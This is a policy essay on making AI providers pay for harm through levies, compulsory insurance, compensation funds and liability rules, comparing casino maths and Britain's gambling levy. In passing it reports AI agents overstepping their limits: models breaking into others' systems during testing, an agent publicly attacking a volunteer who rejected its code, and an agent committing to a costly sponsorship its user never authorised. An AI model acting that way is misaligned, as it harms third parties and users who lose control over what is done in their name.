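# Charging AI Providers for Harm: Levies, Compulsory Insurance and Compensation Funds

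## Uncertain harms, steady revenue and three ways to charge for them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models earn money each time someone uses a model, or each month that a customer subscribes. Customers cannot know beforehand which uses will cause harm, and the company keeps the fee either way. One response is to make the companies pay for the harm through a levy, compulsory insurance or a fund that compensates victims. American legislators are already considering taxes on AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists proposals from Senators Bernie Sanders, Mark Kelly and Elizabeth Warren, and notes that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Some of these plans target AI's gains more than its harms. Sanders's bill, for example, would take a one-time tax in company stock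 to start a public wealth fund.

Four parties matter in deciding who pays. The provider develops a model and sells access to it. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product or work. The user is the person or firm that directs the system in a given case, and a third party is someone who is harmed but has no contract with any of the others. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* describes a case in which Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a discount and a ruling required the airline to honour it. The customer was the user and the airline was the deployer. Often there is no deployer between the provider and the user. OpenAI, for example, develops its own models and also sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

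### The casino comparison

A casino's customers face uncertainty while the casino itself faces very little, and there the arithmetic is exact. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets: 18 red, 18 black and two green zeros. A player who stakes $5 on red wins $5 with probability 18/38 and loses $5 with probability 20/38. The casino's average gain per bet is therefore

$5 × 20/38 − $5 × 18/38 = $0.263,

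or 5.26% of the stake, a percentage known as the house edge. Nobody would notice it on one spin, when the casino simply gains $5 or loses $5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around their average, is $4.99 for a single bet, as Hannum and Cabot calculate in *Casino Math* (2005). That is about nineteen times the average gain.

Over *n* independent bets, the casino's average total gain grows in proportion to *n*, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of *n*. After a million bets, the casino expects to be $263,158 ahead, with a standard deviation of $4,993. The percentages below come from Hannum and Cabot, and the dollar amounts are calculated from them.

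| Number of $5 bets on red | Casino's gain as a share of stakes, 95% range | Casino's gain in dollars, 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −14.71% to 25.24% | −$74 to $126 |
| 1,000 | −1.05% to 11.58% | −$53 to $579 |
| 10,000 | 3.27% to 7.26% | about $1,600 to $3,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06% to 5.46% | about $253,000 to $273,000 |

The range in dollars widens as bets accumulate, but it shrinks as a share of the money staked, and that is enough for the casino to plan its budget.

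An AI provider would be in a similar position if each user faced a small, stable risk and harm to one user did not change the chance of harm to another. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has ten million users and one in 100,000 suffers serious harm each year. Each user would almost certainly avoid serious harm, but the provider should expect about 100 cases, and in nineteen years out of twenty the number would fall between roughly 80 and 120. The provider could therefore budget for a cost that no single user could foresee.

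The weak point is the word "independent". Everyone who uses a given model runs the same software, so one flaw can hurt many people at once. In roulette terms, imagine a million players who all stake $5 on red on the same spin. The casino's average gain is still $263,158, but it now either wins $5 million or loses $5 million. Much weaker links do damage too. If σ is the standard deviation of one bet and ρ the correlation between any two, the standard deviation of the total is

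σ × √(*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]).

With a correlation of only 0.01, the figure for a million bets rises from $4,993 to about $499,000, nearly twice the expected gain. Insurers already worry about correlated losses. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) describes a reinsurance broker's warning about simultaneous losses across industries and countries. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) covers research from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen suggesting that losses can spread even where the providers differ.

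The comparison with a casino is loose in other ways. A casino sets its own odds, whereas nobody has a reliable rate of harm for a chatbot. A chatbot user can also lose far more than the price of a subscription, including a career or a life, while a roulette player can lose only the stake. The two businesses differ morally as well, because a casino profits directly from its players' losses and an AI provider gains nothing when its product injures someone. The comparison therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that a provider can spread and budget for many scattered harms that would ruin an individual.

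### The harms in question

The most serious claims so far concern deaths. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, after a series of conversations with ChatGPT about his mental health. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deliberately designed the product to foster psychological dependency, according to Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). Seven more families sued AI developers that November over alleged psychosis and suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). These are allegations, but in a physical injury case in 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million.

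Financial losses from false output are more mundane and probably far more common. Courts have fined law firms that used AI and cited cases it had invented, while in the Air Canada case the deployer paid. Neither outcome cost the model's developer anything directly, and advocates of charging providers object to this pattern.

Other harms reach people who may never have used the product. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, the largest copyright settlement in history according to Econofact. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Faivre and Cen use this example to show how data centres can raise bills for nearby residents. The casino comparison does not fit these two cases, because the harms come from building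 and running the systems and not from a user's gamble. The argument for charging the provider is then the older one made about pollution, that whoever causes a cost should bear it.

AI can also violate people's rights. Econofact mentions discrimination by software that screens job applications, and invasions of privacy by deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people. Faivre and Cen are generally sympathetic to taxing AI, but they suspect that privacy loss and discrimination may be poorly suited to a tax.

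### Revenue is not profit

AI providers' revenue is stronger than their profits, which matters because the case for charging them often assumes that they profit while others carry the risk. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributes the loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term contracts, and also to $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic had a positive margin of 15%, so whether it counts as profitable depends on which costs are included.

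OpenAI's position is clearer. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. That loss excludes share-based pay, which was another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Adjusted margins, 15% at Anthropic and −109% at OpenAI, are the fairest available comparison, though the companies define revenue differently.

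Even AI providers' revenue is less steady than a casino's, which rests on fixed odds such as the 5.26% edge on red at a two-zero roulette wheel. By Nolan's account, price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively to win customers.

The surest profits go to the companies that supply AI providers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies compete for, had a net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and about 93% of the sales came from data centres. A levy on operating profit would have raised nothing that quarter from Anthropic or OpenAI, and a levy on revenue would have deepened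 their losses. Nvidia has the profit to pay a levy, but it has little say over how another company's chatbot answers a distressed teenager, so the charge would fall on a company far removed from the decisions that cause or prevent harm.

A company without profits can still have plenty of money. Anthropic held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, nearly a hundred times the copyright settlement. But AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts its spending commitments at $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Econofact observes that the lawsuits have arrived before the industry's profits, which pushes companies to pay claims with investors' money and insurance. Citing a 2025 Financial Times report, it says OpenAI had not managed to buy as much cover for emerging AI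 risks as its litigation might require. At least until prices adjust, charging providers therefore largely means charging their investors. That may be fair, since investors chose the risk and third parties did not, but it is a different argument from taking a share of secure profits.

### Three instruments

Charging AI providers can be meant to deter harm, to compensate the people who suffer it, or to raise public money, for instance to pay for inspectors. A charge that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others. It can raise billions without making any product safer, and a scheme can compensate victims generously while charging careless companies no more than careful ones.

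A harm levy is a compulsory charge on providers, justified by the harm that their products cause. It works best as a way to raise money. Companies already know how to file and pay taxes, governments know how to audit them, and in the United States, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass tax measures by simple majority, while other bills may need a supermajority. How well a levy deters harm depends on its base, the quantity on which the government charges it. A charge of 1% of revenue costs a careful provider as much as a reckless one with the same sales. A charge on electricity gives providers a reason to save electricity, but not to improve their chatbots' answers. Victims receive nothing from either charge unless the legislature sets the proceeds aside for them.

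An insurance mandate is a legal duty to hold liability cover, or equivalent security, as a condition of operating. Its main purpose is compensation, since it ensures that money is available when a provider owes damages. It can also deter harm. AI Frontiers describes how insurers of boilers, buildings and cars require inspections and charge riskier customers more, and the same pressure could in principle work on AI companies. A mandate raises no revenue for the state. It also depends heavily on liability law, because liability cover pays only what the policyholder legally owes. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory cover for certain AI applications together with strict liability for some kinds of harm, which means a company owes damages without proof of carelessness. Insurers may not sell the cover, however, because many of them lack the data to price it and fear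 very large losses.

A compensation fund is a pool of money that pays victims directly, usually without proof of fault. Parents like the Raines would not need to show that a company designed its product badly, though they would normally still have to connect the death with the product. A fund is attractive where lawsuits are slow or families can't afford them. But it deters harm poorly if all providers contribute on the same terms, because competitors then pay for part of the harm each provider causes, and a company that spends heavily on safety gets little of the benefit. Charging more to providers with worse safety records would help, if those records can be measured. A legislature that wants a fund also has to raise the money first, from taxpayers or from a levy on the providers.

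## Should the provider, the deployer or the user pay?

The casino comparison suggests charging the party whose gains are certain. The case for charging AI providers on this basis depends on five claims: they can afford to pay, they benefit from the activity, they can spread the cost over many customers, they can prevent the harm, and it is cheap to collect from them. Steady revenue supports only some of these claims.

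A company with regular revenue can pay a claim from current sales or borrow against future ones, even in a year when it makes a loss. It can usually spread the cost over many customers, unless many accidents happen at once. Collecting from a handful of companies with audited accounts also costs a court or tax office far less than collecting from millions of users.

The claim about benefit is weaker, since users benefit too. If a shop would pay up to $500 a year for an AI tool that costs it $320, the shop gains $180, which may be more than the provider earns on the sale. A rule that whoever gains must pay would therefore charge the shop for part of the harm.

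Who can prevent harm depends on what each party knows and controls, not on how steady its revenue is. Nvidia's secure profits give it no control over a chatbot's answers, while a start-up that loses money every month may be the only company able to repair a fault in its own model. Since the 1960s, economists and lawyers have worked on how to identify who can prevent harm.

### An accident in numbers

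Suppose a small shop uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to collect competitors' prices from the web. The shop is the user, and the software company that built the agent on a provider's model is the deployer. Very occasionally, the agent breaks into a stranger's server while looking for prices and wrecks it, which costs the server's owner $1 million.

The figures here are invented, but such break-ins have happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May, and that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems.

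Without precautions, each shop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, so the expected harm is $1,000,000 × 1/10,000, or $100 per shop a year. The provider, the deployer and the user can each take one precaution, and any one of the three would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000 and the expected harm to $20.

| Precaution | Cost per shop per year | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
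| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Provider adds a check that blocks break-ins | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Deployer restricts the agent to approved websites | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| Shop reviews everything the agent does | $60 | $20 | $80 |

Once the provider has added its check, a second precaution is not worthwhile, because it would cost at least $30 and prevent at most $20 of harm.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people could bargain at no cost, they would settle on the cheapest solution regardless of who was legally liable. If the shop were liable, for example, it would rather pay the provider $25 for the check than spend $60 on reviews, and the provider would make $5. If nobody were liable, the owners of servers would buy the check themselves, because paying $20 would spare them $80 of expected harm. The law would affect who ended up richer, but the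 provider would add the check in either case.

Coase also stressed that bargaining is expensive in practice, and here it is nearly impossible. A server's owner does not know which of millions of agents might break in, and cannot negotiate with all their makers. Without liability, the provider would save $20 by leaving out the check, and strangers would suffer $80 more harm.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that where people cannot bargain, the law should generally put the cost on whoever could avoid the accident most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. In the table, it is the provider. But if the shop could get the same protection by telling the agent to read only public pages, at a cost of $5 in staff time, the shop would be the cheapest cost avoider.

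Advocates of charging providers think the table is closer to reality. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill Tsalidis wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that developers are "best positioned to prevent harm" because they alone have access to the training data, test results and control mechanisms. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar argument about the most serious dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. A safeguard in the model also protects every customer, whereas each shop has to repeat its own reviews. When a model breaks into a company during the provider's own tests, there is no outside user or deployer who could have stopped it. These are good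 reasons to expect that providers are often the cheapest cost avoiders, but neither Tsalidis nor Amodei offers measured costs like those in the table.

### Care, use and the ability to pay

People can reduce accidents by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes, for example, that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared how two legal rules affect both choices. Under negligence, injurers pay only for harm caused by their carelessness, while under strict liability they pay whether or not they were careless.

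The provider would add its check under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a court would call it careless to skip a $20 precaution that prevents $80 of expected harm. Once the provider added the check, it would owe nothing, and the remaining $20 of expected harm would fall on strangers. Under strict liability, the provider would add the check because that is cheaper than paying for the accidents it prevents, but it would also have to cover the remaining $20.

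That $20 affects how many shops use the tool. Suppose the tool costs $300 to supply before any spending on safety, and competition keeps its price at cost. The price would then be $320 under negligence and $340 under strict liability. A shop that values the tool at $330 would buy it at $320 and gain $10, while strangers would bear $20 of expected harm. Under strict liability the shop would not buy it, which is better overall because the expected harm exceeds the shop's gain.

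This advantage depends on Shavell's strong assumptions that the parties do not mind risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run, and the analysis leaves aside fairness. If lawsuits cost more than the $10 at stake in that sale, negligence could be the better rule. Victims can also reduce the risk, as when the owner of a server installs security updates, and no liability rule in Shavell's analysis leads both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. The case for strict liability is stronger when victims can do little to protect themselves.

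Neither rule works on someone with few assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied injurers who cannot pay all they owe. If the shop has only $50,000 in assets, that is the most it can lose in an accident that costs a stranger $1 million. Its expected liability is $50,000 × 1/10,000, or $5 a year. A careful instruction would reduce that to $1, but the shop would not spend even $5 on one to save $4.

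More generally, a strictly liable party with assets of *A* saves

*A* × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000)

each year by preventing accidents. It would pay $20 for the provider's check only if *A* was at least $250,000. Under negligence the threshold falls to $200,000, because a party that takes proper care escapes liability completely and therefore saves *A*/10,000. Many shops and some deployers would fall below both thresholds.

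The ability to pay therefore matters for prevention, though not in the way the casino comparison suggests. Money does not give a company control over a model, but among the parties that have some control, liability will influence only those with enough money to lose. For an accident on this scale, a large provider has both some control and enough money.

### Customers and strangers

When the agent harms the shop itself, for instance by deleting its stock records, the parties can divide the risk in their existing contract. A provider could offer a cheap version with no compensation and a more expensive one that covers lost data, and a shop with good backups would probably choose the cheap one. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue strongly for holding AI companies liable, but they would still let developers, users and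 intermediaries waive or divide liability by contract. They make an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract in which to negotiate.

Contracts protect customers only if the customers understand the risk. If shops wrongly believe that the agent never deletes anything, they will not pay extra for a safer one, and providers will have little reason to build it. In Shavell's analysis, liability to customers becomes useful when they misjudge the risk in this way. A business with a legal department can read the terms and ask for test results, but a teenage user who opens a chatbot account has negotiated nothing and can hardly judge the danger.

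There is also some dispute about whether contracts can protect third parties. A comment on Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter, argues that they can help with certain kinds of harm, but concedes that they do not deal with catastrophes. A deployer could, for example, require every shop to buy insurance that pays strangers. That would help the owner of the wrecked server, who had no say in the contract, but only if the deployer had some reason to require it.

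Companies can still shift the cost of harm by contract after the law has made one of them liable to strangers. If the provider must pay the server's owner, it can charge the deployer more, and the deployer can offer a discount to shops that restrict their agents. Lawmakers then have to choose a payer whom victims can find and who has enough money, and they can leave the companies to divide the cost.

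### The case for charging users and deployers

Providers sell general-purpose systems, and users decide what to do with them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Any of the lawyers could have looked up the cases, whereas the provider could not check what they filed.

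In another of Yao's examples, a person reportedly gave a coding agent broad freedom to propose changes to other people's software and to write blog posts. When a volunteer who maintained one of those projects rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer. The person running the agent had not read the post, although reading it first would have taken only a few minutes.

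Deployers often know things about how a model is used that neither the provider nor the user knows. The same model might write jokes for one company and summarise patients' medication for another, and only the second company knows that a wrong number could lead to an overdose. That company can restrict the model's tasks or have a pharmacist check the summaries. A provider that had to guard against harm in every possible setting might make the model worse for everyone.

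Charging only the provider also creates moral hazard, or taking less care because someone else bears the loss. In the version of the example where a $5 instruction prevents the break-in, a shop that never pays for accidents has no financial reason to give that instruction. The provider will spend $20 on its check instead, which wastes $15 per shop. The problem is worse with deliberate misuse, because careful customers would pay higher prices to cover damage done by people who wanted to break in.

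The danger that users will be careless is smaller when they are risking their own health. Few people would be careless with their lives because a company might later compensate their families. The danger is greatest when the harm would fall on strangers, because a user who is not liable may lose nothing.

VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a US Senate bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work and where they fail. Doctors and lawyers who relied on those models would keep their existing duties, so a lawyer who filed a brief without checking it would still be liable to the client.

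George Priest, a law professor at Yale, made a different argument for leaving costs with users in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987). When the law makes producers pay for their customers' injuries, producers in effect sell each customer an insurance policy and add the premium to the price. Priest thought this was bad insurance because a producer usually charges everyone the same price, whereas an insurer can charge according to risk and use deductibles to discourage carelessness. Courts also award money for pain and suffering, which people rarely choose to insure, and lawsuits are an expensive way to pay claims. Compensation for lost earnings rises with salary, so poorer customers end up subsidising richer ones.

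When a provider compensates every customer, those who take precautions subsidize those who don't. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes a shop's own records. The expected loss is $5 a year for a shop with good backups and $35 for one without, and the two kinds are equally common. A provider that compensates both must add the average loss of $20 to its annual price, plus perhaps another $20 for legal disputes. A shop with good backups then pays $40 for protection against an expected loss of $5, when an insurer that could inspect its backups might charge $7. If the shops with good backups stop buying the tool, the average loss among the rest rises to $35, and the extra charge rises to $70 if legal costs stay in proportion.

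Priest's argument is strong for business customers who can insure themselves, and for losses that remain after the provider has taken reasonable care. It does not justify excusing a provider that left out the $20 check. The argument is weaker for strangers. The server's owner could insure against break-ins, but the provider would still have no reason to prevent the next one unless the insurer could recover the payout from the provider.

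### Sharing the cost

If all three parties can prevent some accidents, the law could make them share the cost. Fixed shares are easy to administer but can weaken the incentive of the party best placed to act. If the law charged 20% of each loss to the provider and 40% each to the deployer and the shop, the $20 check would save the provider only 20% of $80, or $16, so the provider would leave it out. The deployer would save $32, so it would spend $30 on restricting the agent to approved websites. The restriction would protect strangers just as well but cost $10 more than the check. The deployer could offer to pay for the provider's check instead, if it knew such a check was possible.

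A court can avoid this by basing each party's share on what that party failed to do. A shop that ordered a break-in would then pay more than one whose agent had ignored a clear restriction. Yao proposes that courts use the log of an agent's instructions and actions to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised the search for a slot, but not a payment of that size. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

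Yao would treat an agent that changes its own goals somewhat like an employee who leaves their work to pursue private business, and would also apply strict product liability. If the user controlled every step, Yao would apply the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings. Dividing liability this way is more sensible than blaming one party for everything, but it requires good records, most of which the provider may hold. Tsalidis would require developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and would let courts draw conclusions against a developer that could not produce them.

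Even if a court divides the blame correctly, the victim may not be paid in full. Suppose a court finds the shop 60% responsible for the $1 million accident and the provider 40%, and the shop has only $50,000. If each pays only its own share, the server's owner receives $400,000 from the provider and $50,000 from the shop, and loses $550,000. Under joint and several liability, the owner could collect the full $1 million from the provider. The provider could then seek the shop's share, but it would recover at most $50,000 and bear at least $950,000 of the loss.

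Joint and several liability can make a provider pay for the whole loss even if it was less than half to blame. But if the deployer and user can't pay, fixed shares would leave most of the loss with a victim who was not to blame at all. The provider can also refuse risky customers, charge them more or require them to carry insurance, while the victim can do none of these things. For harm to strangers, joint and several liability with a right to recover from careless deployers and users therefore seems better than fixed shares or charging the provider alone. Its main drawback is that providers may turn away small customers who can't prove that they are safe.

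### American proposals and company positions

The Trump administration favours liability but has not said clearly who should be liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. In October a White House task force told AI companies to remedy "any and all harm" from incidents involving their models. But courts have decided few relevant cases. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Yao explains that under California's AB 316, companies and users cannot escape liability simply by arguing that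 the AI acted autonomously.

After a draft of Anthropic's proposed federal AI safety bill leaked in October, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft preserved state common law on liability, the rules that judges have developed case by case. He added that the draft's threshold for serious risks "does not absolve companies of liability". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement at length and attacks the draft as too weak for other reasons. Anthropic's position on liability protects AI companies less than some alternatives would, but it doesn't answer Hayum's question.

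OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for some disasters, according to a WIRED report summarised in *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*. The bill covers disasters in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would avoid liability if it had published the required safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this kind of exchange the "carrot" and ordinary lawsuits the "stick".

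Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball expects competing private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a single regulator would.

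If the shop's owner had deliberately ordered the break-in, a certified provider would probably owe nothing, and the victim could sue only the shop, which has $50,000. Certification might well get the provider to add its check. But like a negligence rule, it would leave strangers to bear some of the remaining harm, and the tool's price would not reflect that harm. Weil and Arnold warn more generally that protection from lawsuits greatly reduces a company's incentive to take any precaution that the rules do not specifically require. That objection is stronger against the Illinois bill, which mainly requires reports, than against Ball's plan, which sets a higher standard of care.

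The Future of Life Institute proposes nearly the opposite of the Illinois bill for disasters of similar size. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, by Tsalidis, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable when a model causes 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage from separate events within twelve months would count together, so wrecking more than a thousand servers one at a time over a year might trigger the law. Deployers and users would owe nothing under this law, though other laws could still make them liable.

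For smaller harms, the institute's product liability bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model. Developers, distributors and deployers whose own conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable for a defective model. Victims would still have to prove a defect. If the provider in the example added its check and a break-in happened anyway, a court might find no defect and leave the owner with the loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also treats software as a product.

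Both model bills would cancel contracts in which a deployer promises to cover the developer's liability. Tsalidis justifies this by saying that developers routinely push liability onto businesses that can do little to test the model. This is a fair concern about small deployers that must accept standard terms. But a large bank may know more than the provider about how its staff will use a model, and a ban would prevent the two companies from assigning the cost to whichever can prevent harm more cheaply. Weil and Arnold's approach, which leaves companies free to divide the cost once victims are protected, seems better for such deployers.

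Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A deployer that retrained a model could take on a provider's duties under bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, which would treat someone who "substantially modifies" an AI product as its developer.

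The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the division of responsibility that the theory supports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A shop's agent that broke into a server while looking for prices would seem to fit that description. If the shop had ordered the break-in, it would be the more natural defendant, although much depends on whose intention counts. The bill is still a discussion draft and has one Republican sponsor. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the bill's outline in November, emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers. Penalties may deter companies, but they normally go to the government rather than the victim.

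The liability rules in these proposals assign costs only after harm occurs, although some of the bills would also let the government block dangerous models in advance. Weil and Arnold prefer liability to a tax on AI risk, which they call impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. They expect courts will generally be able to trace a harm to a particular AI system afterwards. This is plausible when an intruder leaves records on a server, but much less so when a job applicant never learns that a model rejected her.

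## Levies on revenue and the example of gambling duties

A government can collect a levy without proving that a company harmed anyone in particular. Britain has done this with gambling since April 2025. Nearly every licensed gambling company pays a small share of what its customers lose, and the government spends the money on researching, preventing and treating gambling harm.

### The British statutory levy

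The levy is charged on gross gambling yield, which is the stakes a company receives minus the winnings it pays out, before deducting its own costs. If customers stake £100 and win back £96, the yield is £4. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators and suppliers of gambling software pay 1.1% of the previous year's yield or its equivalent. Physical casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, while bingo halls, adult arcades and racecourse bookmakers pay 0.2%. Family arcades and pool betting companies pay the lowest rate, 0.1%. The National Lottery has its own legal framework and does not pay the levy.

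The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) sets these rates. DCMS explained in its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) that the rates differ because some kinds of gambling have a stronger link with harm and some have higher fixed costs. A physical casino has to pay for a building and croupiers, so it keeps less of its yield than a website does.

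Ministers set the total size of the levy to meet a budget, not for either of these reasons. They thought research, prevention and treatment needed £90 million to £100 million a year. The regulator's data showed that their first proposed rates would raise only about £84 million, so ministers increased the rates slightly. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year.

The regulator, the Gambling Commission, collects the levy, and operators already have to report their yield to it. Under the process described in the Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025), an online casino with a yield of £40 million between April 2025 and March 2026 would receive an invoice for £440,000 on 1 September 2026. It would have to pay in full before 1 October or risk losing its licence. The levy covers only gambling by customers who are physically in Great Britain. The Commission at first invoiced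 some companies for income from abroad as well, then cancelled those invoices and promised refunds by the end of February 2026. The first-year total, which the government published in December 2025, may therefore be slightly too high.

Before the levy, gambling companies had to contribute to organisations working on gambling harm, but the Commission could not set the amount. Contributions varied widely, and four large operators gave most of the money. DCMS also found that people suspected the industry of influencing how recipients spent it. Under the levy, public bodies choose the recipients. About 20% goes to research, mainly through the national funding agency UK Research and Innovation, and 30% goes to prevention through health officials in England and the Scottish and Welsh governments. The remaining 50% pays for treatment, which NHS England and the two devolved governments commission.

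None of the levy money compensates individuals. Someone who has lost £50,000 to an online casino may get treatment for addiction, but the levy will not repay the loss, and a family that lost its home as a result gets no money either. The levy is also small compared with the harm. An official review estimated that gambling harm costs government and society between £1.05 billion and £1.77 billion a year in England alone, excluding some effects that could not be priced. Even if England received the whole levy, it would cover only 7% to 11% of that cost.

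### Gambling duties

Britain's ordinary taxes on gambling, known as duties, raise much more than the levy. *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the duty on online casino games, slots and similar games brought in £590 million in July 2026 alone. That is nearly five times what the levy raised in a year. The money funds general public spending and is not reserved for people whom gambling has harmed.

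Most duties have the same base as the levy but far higher rates. The duty rates below come from HM Treasury's *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling* (2025).

| Type of gambling | Levy, share of yield | Duty, share of yield |
|---|---|---|
| Online casino games and slots | 1.1% | 40% (21% before April 2026) |
| Online sports betting | 1.1% | 15%, rising to 25% in April 2027 |
| Betting shops | 0.5% | 15% |
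| Bingo halls | 0.2% | None (10% before April 2026) |

Online bets on British horse races will still be taxed at 15%, because bookmakers already pay a separate charge on them. According to the Horserace Betting Levy Board's *Bookmaker Levy*, that charge is 10% of an operator's profits above £500,000 on those bets. The money supports horse racing, so even a gambling levy need not be related to harm.

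The Treasury gives several reasons for taxing online gaming more heavily than betting in a shop. One reason is harm. The rate of problem gambling, defined as a score of 8 or more on a problem gambling scale, is over five times as high among online slots players as among all recent gamblers. Online games also cost less to run and employ fewer people, which makes them more profitable and so gives companies a reason to steer customers from sports betting towards slots.

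The new rates weaken that reason. Before April 2026 an operator kept 79p of each £1 of yield from online slots after duty, and 85p of each £1 from online sports bets. From April 2027 it will keep 60p and 75p, widening the gap from 6p to 15p. Sports bets may still be less profitable, since bookmakers also pay for things like media rights and staff to set odds. But the duty now does more to discourage the riskier product. The levy can do little to discourage it, because it takes only 1.1p of each £1 of yield.

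### Stakes, yield or profit

The choice of base matters as much as the rate. The accounts below belong to an invented online casino.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stakes, or turnover | £1,000 million |
| Winnings paid to customers | £960 million |
| Gross gambling yield | £40 million |
| Staff, software, advertising and other costs | £16 million |
| Duty at 40% of yield | £16 million |
| Net profit before the levy | £8 million |

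A levy of 1.1% on stakes would cost the casino £11 million and turn its profit into a loss. The same rate would cost it £440,000 if charged on yield and £88,000 if charged on profit. To raise £440,000, the government would need a rate of 0.044% on stakes, 1.1% on yield or 5.5% on profit.

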